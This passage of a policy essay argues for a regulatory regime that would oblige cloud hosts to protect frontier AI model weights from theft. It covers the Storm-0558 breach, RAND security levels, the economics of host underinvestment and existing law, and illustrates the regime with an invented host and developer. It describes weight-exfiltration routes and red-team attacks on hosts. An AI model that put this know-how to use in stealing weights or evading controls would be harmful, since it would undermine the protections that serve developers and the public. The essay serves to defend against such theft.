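But Microsoft chose these measures and reported them itself, and coverage can be high and still leave serious gaps. If the company had a million pairs of users and devices, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 without the protection. In 2021 Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through one engineer's laptop, which came with a company Microsoft had bought.

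### Who secures a model in someone else's cloud

A frontier AI developer and its host divide security work much as a bank and its cloud provider do. The table shows the usual division when a developer rents machines from a host.

| Part of the work | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|
| Guarding the buildings | Host |
| Buying, checking and maintaining servers and AI chips | Host |
| Controlling what data centre staff and cloud administrators can reach | Host |
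| Keeping customers on shared machines apart (virtualisation) | Host |
| Storing encryption keys safely | Host, while the developer decides who may use them |
| Managing the developer's accounts and permissions | Developer |
| Writing and checking the code that trains and runs the model | Developer |
| Limiting which of the developer's own staff can reach the weights | Developer |
| Watching for suspicious activity | Developer for its own systems, host for the layers below |

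Amazon says in its safety framework for frontier models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that the machines that train and run AI models on AWS use its Nitro system. Nitro provides confidential computing, which protects data during processing, including from the people who operate the machine. It also says that it runs groups of these machines in isolated networks.

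On the developers' side, Anthropic described its controls in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the safety standard it introduced that month for its most capable models. These controls include requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions, restricting the software on staff computers and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people need access to the weights during training, and calls for a dedicated team to watch who has access and how they use it.

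The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under half an hour over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the developer limited the connection to 1 megabyte a second, the copying would take about 23 days, giving the developer much longer to notice. The limit is less useful against someone who controls the host's network or has physical access to the machines, who may be able to avoid the restricted connection.

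This dependence led to a public argument in November 2025. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than its host's security allows. Anthropic had promised to protect its models against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract the weights if a senior executive approved. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as elsewhere, but said he could not discuss specific partners.

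Much of the argument was about whether the host's employees count as "insiders". Anthropic's policy did not promise to protect weights from insiders who had access to the systems that process them. One Anthropic employee thought this exclusion naturally covered a host's staff too, while Habryka called that reading a stretch. If the broader reading is right, the policy made no promise about some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

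Habryka's general claim is too strong in principle, because good confidential computing could protect weights even on a host's compromised machine. It is closer to the truth for current hardware, which offers limited protection against someone with physical access. The 2023 intrusion also suggests that theft by an outsider who compromises the host is more likely than theft by the host itself. An outsider who got control of part of Microsoft's system could read the State Department's email.

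Anthropic designed the controls described in its 2025 report to stop attackers who do not work for a government. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last updated in October 2026, Anthropic still aims to be highly protected against "most attackers" and says it cannot guarantee a specific level of protection in future. These defences may therefore not be meant to stop a group like Storm-0558.

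The division of work between host and customer can also change. In October, Anthropic added goals for data centre security and platform security because it is building its own data centres and increasingly using machines without a host's virtualisation layer. With these changes, it will have to do more of the host's work itself.

### What stronger protection would require

Many later proposals build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The study identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the study. The lowest levels are meant to protect against opportunistic criminals, and the highest, Security Level 5, against the most capable states. RAND later applied the same approach to the research insights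 behind a model, which are harder to protect because more people know them.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the highest level into draft requirements. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The systems that hold the weights would have no connection to outside networks, and people would enter secure areas one at a time through a double door. Shielded racks would stop electronic signals from leaking out, and AI chips would protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer.

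A developer that rents its machines could not do most of this without help from its cloud provider and chip supplier. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on the computer's main processor, and chip makers do not design such protections to withstand physical attacks. New chip features take years to develop, so if a developer asks for them only after a serious threat appears, they will arrive too late.

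In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more optimistic about the narrower task of running finished models. It argues that companies could already build very secure data centres for this purpose. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and strict rules on physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency services and trials. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work under those restrictions.

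In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had given less attention to physical security.

### Why a host may turn down a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costing a cloud host $50 million a year would make it much harder for intruders to copy a developer's weights, cutting the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cause $10 billion of harm, the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $200 million a year.

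The host would bear $20 million of that expected loss, mostly through customers who leave after a theft. The developer would bear $80 million, because a competitor could use a model that was expensive to train. The public would bear the other $100 million. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version, or that a rival country could gain years of progress.

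A host that considers only its own interests will decline, because it would spend $50 million to save $20 million. The developer could change the host's decision by contributing more than $30 million. If the developer paid $45 million a year, the host would come out $15 million ahead and the developer $35 million ahead. The public would also get its $100 million of protection without paying for it.

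The two companies could instead agree that the host will compensate the developer for any theft that comes through the host's systems. The host would then face the developer's $80 million as well as its own $20 million, so it would build the safeguard. But the developer would have to prove how the thief got in, and even Microsoft could not find out how Storm-0558 obtained the key it used. Paying the host directly for the safeguard avoids this problem, though the developer still needs a way to check that the host has built it.

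Neither contract takes the public's loss into account. That omission doesn't matter when the safeguard costs $50 million, but it does at a higher cost.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Would the host build it alone? | Could a contract with the developer pay for it? | Is it worth building for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| $50 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| $120 million | No | No | Yes |
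| $250 million | No | No | No |

The safeguard costs $120 million but saves the two companies only $100 million, so they would sensibly leave it out. But everyone together would gain $80 million a year from it.

Members of the public could in theory pay the difference, but if the $100 million were spread over 100 million people, each would gain only $1 a year, far too little to justify the trouble of negotiating. Each person would also be protected whether or not they paid, so most would leave the payment to others. A government could pay on their behalf or require the safeguard by law, but neither would be a private contract.

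Even the $50 million safeguard could be hard to arrange if it protected several developers. If four developers each bore $20 million of the loss, at least two would have to contribute to cover the host's $30 million shortfall, and each would prefer the others to pay.

### Reasons to expect hosts to invest anyway

Hosts might lose more from a theft than the example assumes. All of a cloud provider's customers have to trust it, so one serious failure could lose it business unrelated to AI. In the debate about Anthropic's commitments, one participant argued that Microsoft would lose far more in market value if it were caught stealing weights than it could gain from them. Habryka also thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three hosts would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%.

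That argument applies better to deliberate theft than to carelessness. It is obvious to a company that stealing from a customer would be disastrous, but much less obvious that delaying the replacement of an old key is dangerous. Microsoft's large programme since 2023 shows that bad publicity can lead to heavy spending, but most of that spending came after the harm.

Governments can also demand better security as customers. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that they set security conditions for the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from, and argued that this would work much like general regulation because many developers use the same American clouds. This could be effective if governments wrote specific conditions and checked that suppliers met them. Selling to the government was not enough to make Microsoft secure in 2023, when the intrusion's victims included two American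 government departments.

The strongest reason for optimism is that hosts have few frontier AI customers, and each spends a great deal. eido-askayo's *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a further $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure. A customer of that size can ask for inspections and special equipment that a small bank could never get, and it has specialists who know what to request.

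Anthropic can move some of its work if one host refuses, since it uses AWS, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other suppliers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. But using more hosts gives attackers more places to look for the weights. If each of four hosts had an independent 1% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3.9% a year. Long contracts and a shortage of computing capacity also make it harder to leave a host, and a developer that badly needs more chips may give up security terms to get them.

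Some hosts also own shares in the developers they serve, so they bear part of the developer's losses, but a host in the example would need a 37.5% stake to build the $50 million safeguard voluntarily. Competing with a developer gives a host less reason to protect it. Amazon develops its own models, and an analyst told Fortune (2026) that Amazon would not suffer much if the leading developer ran into trouble.

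Large AI developers can therefore probably get their cloud hosts to pay for many safeguards that protect the developers themselves, but they have much less reason to bargain for safeguards that protect people outside the contract.

### How good is the evidence that hosts invest too little?

The board's report on Microsoft is the best evidence, because it draws on interviews with the company and its competitors. It shows that a leading host went years without affordable protections while its customers suffered much of the harm. But the report concerns one company's identity systems before 2024, and there appears to be no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through a cloud host.

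Microsoft's practice of charging extra for security logs supports the same conclusion. A customer that detects an intrusion can protect others by reporting it, as the State Department did, so the charge made the whole system less safe. The board found that some other providers also charged for detailed logs and said that all of them should stop. This evidence therefore covers more providers than the evidence about signing keys does.

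It is harder to tell whether the weaknesses in AI chips result from spending too little on security. Chips may fall short of Security Level 5 because the extra protection would cost more than it is worth to most customers. Habryka also believed that most of the measures in an Anthropic report on protecting models during use were not yet standard in data centres, and he suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He offered little evidence for the comparison and said he was not confident of it.

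Developers also leave security gaps. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, though nobody took any model weights. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. The flaw was in access that Anthropic had given the contractors, so better security at its cloud hosts would probably not have prevented the misuse.

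## A critical-provider regime for clouds that host frontier AI

A cloud host and an AI developer negotiating over security have little reason to pay for a safeguard that mainly protects the public. Financial regulators faced a similar problem with outages and took direct powers over financial firms' suppliers. Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for similar powers over hosts of frontier AI, under which an authority would designate hosts, set a standard for protecting model weights and order repairs. But researchers have proposed many of the parts since 2024.

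### Proposals for regulating AI hosts

Much of the later discussion starts from a paper by eight researchers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that companies that supply computing power should take on four roles in AI regulation:

- securers, which protect models and other sensitive data from theft;
- record keepers, which log who uses how much computing power;
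- verifiers, which check customers' identities and what developers tell the government;
- enforcers, which cut off customers that break the rules.

Only the first role is about securing the host's own systems. In the other three, the host polices its customers for the government, much as banks watch for money laundering.

The paper also briefly discusses oversight of the hosts, suggesting spot checks and perhaps licences like those held by operators of other critical infrastructure. It says prudential regulation, a term usually applied to the rules that keep banks sound, may be needed in the longer term, but it doesn't work out what those rules would contain. It presents its ideas as a basis for debate, not a finished policy.

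The US government briefly moved in this direction. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring frontier developers and cloud providers to report to it, including on cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal. The proposal followed an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design for a mandatory security regime. It covers American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, but not the examination of banks' suppliers. One of its four options is a law that would sort AI developers into three tiers by the computing power used to train their models. Developers in the top tier would have to defend against foreign states and let government teams try to break in. The law would apply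 to a cloud provider only if it also developed models.

Other proposals focus more on the data centre. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, calls for a dedicated security standard and for companies to share information about incidents and near misses with governments. It argues that private firms probably spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require AI companies to tell the government how they protect their model weights. It adds that auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed, anonymised reports on how customers use them, but the purpose would be to detect unauthorised training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly suggests that cloud providers report unusually heavy use of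 finished models.

### What existing law already covers

Several laws already regulate hosts or frontier developers, but none appears to require a host to show that it could stop a foreign state from copying a customer's weights.

| Law or agreement | Who has the duties | Status in early December 2026 | Gap at the host's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS 2 directive | Cloud and data centre operators, among others | In force, through national laws | No specific standard for model weights |
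| EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | In force for these models | Reaches a separate host only through its contract with the developer |
| UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Cloud services, larger data centres and critical suppliers, among others | Still in Parliament in late November | No specific standard for model weights |
| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | Developers | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | No duties on a company that only hosts models |
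| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies that signed it | Voluntary | No legal force |

NIS 2 comes closest to direct oversight of hosts. Large cloud providers must manage their cyber risks, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. National authorities can inspect them, give binding instructions and fine them up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or more if national law allows. An authority could therefore order a host to replace an old signing key, which the ESAs can only recommend under DORA. But the directive covers 18 sectors and sets a general duty to take measures proportionate to the risk, so the authority and the host would have to argue over how much protection a frontier model needs.

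The AI Act is more specific about what must be protected. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". A developer that rents this infrastructure has to get that protection from its host by contract. Financial regulators dealt with clouds the same way before DORA, though a leading AI developer has much more bargaining power than a small bank.

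The UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it covers data centres with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs. It puts the communications regulator, Ofcom, in charge of them. Fines for serious breaches could reach £17 million or 4% of global turnover (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*).

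Electrical load is a reasonable sign of how much disruption an outage would cause, but a poor sign of whether a site holds valuable model weights. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 12 chips that hold 180 gigabytes each. If each chip and its supporting equipment drew 2 kilowatts, the installation would need 24 kilowatts, about a fortieth of the lower threshold. The bill's separate rules for cloud services might still cover such a site.

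The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). One government amendment, tabled in October, is meant to help ministers understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The new duties on data centres will start only after further regulations and codes of practice (Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*).

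Singapore has gone further by licensing large data centres. In October 2026 its parliament passed a law that covers about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of Singapore turnover (The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*). The law shows that a government can oversee cloud infrastructure without going through financial regulators. But its thresholds depend on revenue and electrical capacity, so they could also miss a small site that holds valuable model weights.

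In the United States, California requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The most relevant federal document for hosts is a draft on AI data centre security that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that the draft divides responsibility between data centre operators, their tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though NIST's publications often become conditions of government contracts. It leaves physical security, staff and parts of the supply chain to a separate project.

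Congress has considered binding rules, but not for the security of cloud hosts. A bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to new frontier models at least 21 days before release. His companion bill would require data centres to disclose their water and electricity use. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bills as unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends.

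### How a regime for AI hosts could work

A regime for AI hosts could keep the structure of financial oversight but change most of its contents. The hypothetical design below combines parts of DORA and the British regime with ideas from the proposals above.

| Element | In finance | For AI hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for designation | How many financial firms use the supplier, and how important they are | Holding the weights of a frontier model, or renting out enough chips to train one |
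| Overseer | Financial authorities | A civilian security regulator that works with intelligence agencies |
| Standard | Keep or restore important services during disruption | Stop a foreign state from copying the weights |
| Evidence | Documents, self-assessments, exercises and inspections | The same, plus simulated attacks planned with classified intelligence |
| Incident reports | Mainly actual disruption or serious threats to customers' assets | Suspected intrusions and near misses as well |
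| Sanctions | Fines for withholding information in the EU; limits on business in the UK | Fines for leaving a weakness unrepaired; a ban on hosting new frontier models |

**Trigger.** The new regime would designate a host as soon as it held the weights of one frontier model in a form that someone with control of the host's systems could use. An encrypted backup that the host could not unlock would not count. DORA's 10% test would miss a host with a single customer, even if that customer had the most capable model.

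The regulator would need a list of frontier models, and Warner's bill suggests a way to make one. It would define a frontier model by its ability to do tasks that pose serious risks, and have developers enter such models in a public register before release.

But the register would come too late for a model still in training, whose weights a thief could already copy. The regime therefore also needs a trigger based on computing power. Heim and colleagues describe how a host could estimate this from billing data, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they are likely to achieve, and the rental time. A customer might rent 50,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed:

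50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This is just above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which RAND's illustrative top tier begins. The host would notify the regulator when the customer booked the chips.

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several hosts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new methods may allow frontier training on scattered hardware. Hosts could compare how fast each customer uses computing power and how much it uses in total, but they would have to share information. A developer that escaped notice during training would still bring its hosts into the regime once it registered the finished model.

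Financial supervisors know how a bank depends on a supplier, but few know how a foreign intelligence service would secretly copy a file. RAND's proposal would assign oversight to an institute within the US Commerce Department, which could call on specialists at the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It makes sense to leave the final decision with a civilian regulator, because an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may want to keep it secret for its own use.

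The regime should also cover hosts that run their own models, such as Google, and hosts that have invested in their customers. Heim and colleagues point out that such companies share an interest in rapid progress and could collude in false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and a channel for whistleblowers.

The regulator could start from RAND's scale of five security levels, which describes the attackers that a set of defences should stop. It could not demand Level 5, the highest, immediately. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were between Levels 2 and 3. The estimate is undated and informal, but if it is roughly right, Level 5 is still a long way off. A realistic rule might require Level 3 within a year of designation and Level 4 within three years, with Level 5 to follow once hosts could meet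 it.

General security certificates would not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where the assumptions behind common standards, including ISO 27001, do not hold in data centres that train frontier models. The regulator could start with a final version of NIST's guidance and add requirements for physical security and staff.

The regulator would send a team to attack the host, using methods that intelligence agencies had seen foreign states use. A self-assessment wouldn't be enough evidence, because it can't show that a host would stop an attacker whose methods it doesn't know. The team would try to steal a decoy file of the same size as the real weights, so that a successful theft would not put a model at risk.

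A failed test attack would be encouraging but not conclusive. If the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that a host has a serious weakness, and a test finds such a weakness 60% of the time when one exists, one failed attack lowers the chance to about 29%. A second independent failure lowers it to about 14%. The regulator would need to repeat the tests and vary the methods.

**Incident reports.** The host would have to report signs of a possible intrusion, such as a stolen password or an unexplained data transfer, even without proof of theft, because a theft leaves the original weights in place. RAND's proposal would require reports of significant security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and a quarterly summary of smaller ones. Such a duty would have covered cases like a significant 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company chose not to report to the authorities because it believed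 the attacker was acting alone, according to IAPS.

Hosts would also have to tell the regulator about serious flaws in their own systems. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), cloud providers still don't fully disclose flaws that they can fix without their customers' help. Microsoft and Google have agreed to publish the critical ones, but they decide which flaws count as critical. Confidential reports would let the regulator see patterns across hosts without publishing details that attackers could use.

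**Sanctions.** The regulator could order a repair, as British regulators can, and fine a host that didn't comply. Neither financial regime provides such a fine. RAND's illustrative fines for critical violations start at $10 million, rise by $5 million for each day the problem continues, and could be capped at 2% of yearly revenue. If the same scale applied to hosts, one that refused to spend $120 million on a safeguard would owe that much in fines after 22 days. For a host with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the 2% cap would be $1 billion.

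If a host still refused, the regulator could bar it from taking on new frontier models. Ordering existing customers to leave would interrupt their services, and moving the weights in a hurry would create new copies that someone could steal. A complete ban should therefore be a last resort, as it is in finance.

### One year at an invented host

Suppose a cloud host, Ridgeway, stores and runs the models of Halden, the invented developer that supplies 3,000 EU banks. In January the regulator designates Ridgeway because it holds Halden's weights. Ridgeway has three months to list all copies of the weights and everyone who has access to them. Its engineers find two unneeded copies left over from maintenance and delete them.

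In February a smaller developer, Tarn, rents 50,000 chips for 60 days to train a new model. Ridgeway notifies the regulator but doesn't tell Halden, which competes with Tarn. From then on, Ridgeway has to protect Tarn's unfinished weights to the same standard.

In May the regulator's team attacks by taking over a contractor's account and reaching the management network, which engineers use to repair machines. Halden has limited how fast data can leave the main network, but not the management network. The team copies a 2-terabyte decoy at 20 megabytes a second, which takes about 28 hours, and Ridgeway notices on the third day.

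The regulator drafts an order capping outgoing data on the management network at 1 megabyte a second and requiring an alarm within a day. A thief would have only about 4% of the file when the alarm went off. Ridgeway objects that the cap could delay repairs after an outage, because its engineers need to download large diagnostic files. The regulator agrees to let Ridgeway lift the cap in an emergency if one of its own managers and one at each affected developer approve.

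The work costs Ridgeway $30 million. Halden might have shared the cost if it had known about the weakness, but it had no right to attack Ridgeway's management network to look for weaknesses. Tarn could not have afforded to contribute much, but its weights get the same protection.

In August an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group can break into a type of network switch that Ridgeway uses. The regulator orders Ridgeway to update the switches within ten days. The regulator shows a summary of the intelligence to two Ridgeway employees with security clearance but can't tell them the source. If the update causes an outage, customers will blame Ridgeway, which won't be able to explain publicly why it acted so fast.

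In October someone logs in with a former contractor's password. Ridgeway reports this to the regulator and both developers within 72 hours. Investigators find no large transfer, but the records from one old switch go back only 30 days, so they can't rule out an earlier theft. The regulator orders Ridgeway to keep these records for at least a year.

The test team returns in November and fails to get in through Ridgeway's systems. But it tricks one of Tarn's researchers into revealing a password, and finds that the researcher's account can download Tarn's whole model. Ridgeway has done everything the regulator asked, and the regulator has no power to make Tarn change its permissions.

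### How far the comparison with finance holds

Tarn's mistake shows a difference from finance that matters here. DORA's last resort works through the banks, which financial authorities already regulate, but most governments have no comparable authority over AI developers. Direct fines would let the regulator put pressure on the host, but someone would also need to set rules for the developer's staff, code and permissions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating everything a frontier developer does that creates risk, including how it guards against insiders. RAND's proposal would cover much of the developer's side, so the two regimes would work best together, preferably under the same regulator.

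For this reason, rules for hosts could not replace general AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that rules for data centres can achieve some aims, but argues that regulation through computing power is unsuitable for a broad system of AI governance. That criticism is fair for plans that would rely on hosts to judge what their customers' models do, but it has less force against a regime that requires hosts only to secure their own systems.

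The largest AI developers can also demand better terms from cloud providers than most banks can. The regulator could therefore leave many ordinary protections to contracts and concentrate on those that mainly protect the public. But a developer may have less bargaining power than its spending suggests. The Atlantic Council observes that AI chips are so scarce that organisations may accept weaker security to get them sooner. It also argues that the companies building the most important AI systems can't demand transparency from their infrastructure providers. That is probably too strong for the largest developers, but it fits smaller ones like Tarn.

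It would be even harder than in finance to tell whether the regime was working, because regulators can count outages, but some thefts may never come to light. A host might also concentrate on passing the tests. The regulator could reduce that problem by staging surprise attacks with changing methods, and it could publish how often they succeeded across all hosts. But those figures would measure hosts only against the regulator's team, which might be less skilled than a foreign state's.

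Independent investigations after serious incidents would help too. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, but the US government dissolved it in early 2025. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to restore it with the power to compel evidence.

Oversight could also make theft easier if it were badly run. The regulator's files would be an obvious target because they would describe weaknesses at every major host, and foreign agencies would try to recruit its inspectors. IAPS notes that attackers often breach even high-security government systems. The regulator could limit the damage by leaving the most sensitive documents on the host's premises and giving each inspector access to only one host. In 2019 Amazon reportedly insisted that Federal Reserve examiners read documents on Amazon's laptops. The same rule would be sensible here, as long as the regulator decided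 what its inspectors could see.

The regulator would also not need a copy of the weights. Warner's bill on frontier models, by contrast, would require developers to make them available to the NSA, which could create another target. Built-in monitoring on AI chips would pose a similar danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that it would amount to a government-mandated security flaw.

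The cost of compliance could strengthen the largest hosts. If the regime cost every host $100 million a year, a host with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $1 billion would spend 10%. Some smaller hosts would stop serving frontier developers, leaving the developers with fewer alternatives and less bargaining power. RAND found that small firms already struggle with the security rules for American defence contractors.

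A regulator could reduce the cost by offering free tests and by allowing a small host to secure one separate site instead of its whole network. It should not set a lower standard for small hosts, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whichever host they come from. The Atlantic Council warns that newer clouds specialising in AI may have less mature security than the hyperscalers. If some of them can't protect a frontier model, it is better for them to sell computing power for other purposes. An official standard might also help those that can, because they could use it to prove to developers that they are as secure as Amazon or Microsoft.

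Geography is probably the biggest obstacle for the UK and the EU. The main hosts and most frontier developers are American, and a developer can keep copies of the same weights in several countries. If it has one copy in each of three countries, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 3%.

| Where the regime applies | Chance of theft at each covered site | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
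|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3.0% |
| In one country | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| In all three | 0.2% | 0.6% |

A British or European regime would therefore help, but most of the risk would remain until other countries acted. American law could cover far more of the hosts' engineers, central software and data centres. Even an American regime would need other countries to cooperate, because developers and hosts could move work to countries with weaker rules, and IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West.

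Heim and colleagues suggest governments could make access to advanced chips depend on joining a common system of oversight. They acknowledge this might damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies stayed ahead. Their proposal also assumes the US government wants such a system. In 2026 the federal government mostly relied on voluntary arrangements, including an executive order under which developers can submit models for security testing before release. According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and the Treasury Secretary has reportedly discussed the idea with them. Such a body could set security rules for both hosts and developers if both joined. But its members would pay for protections that mostly benefit others, so it would probably need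 government backing to make those rules strict.
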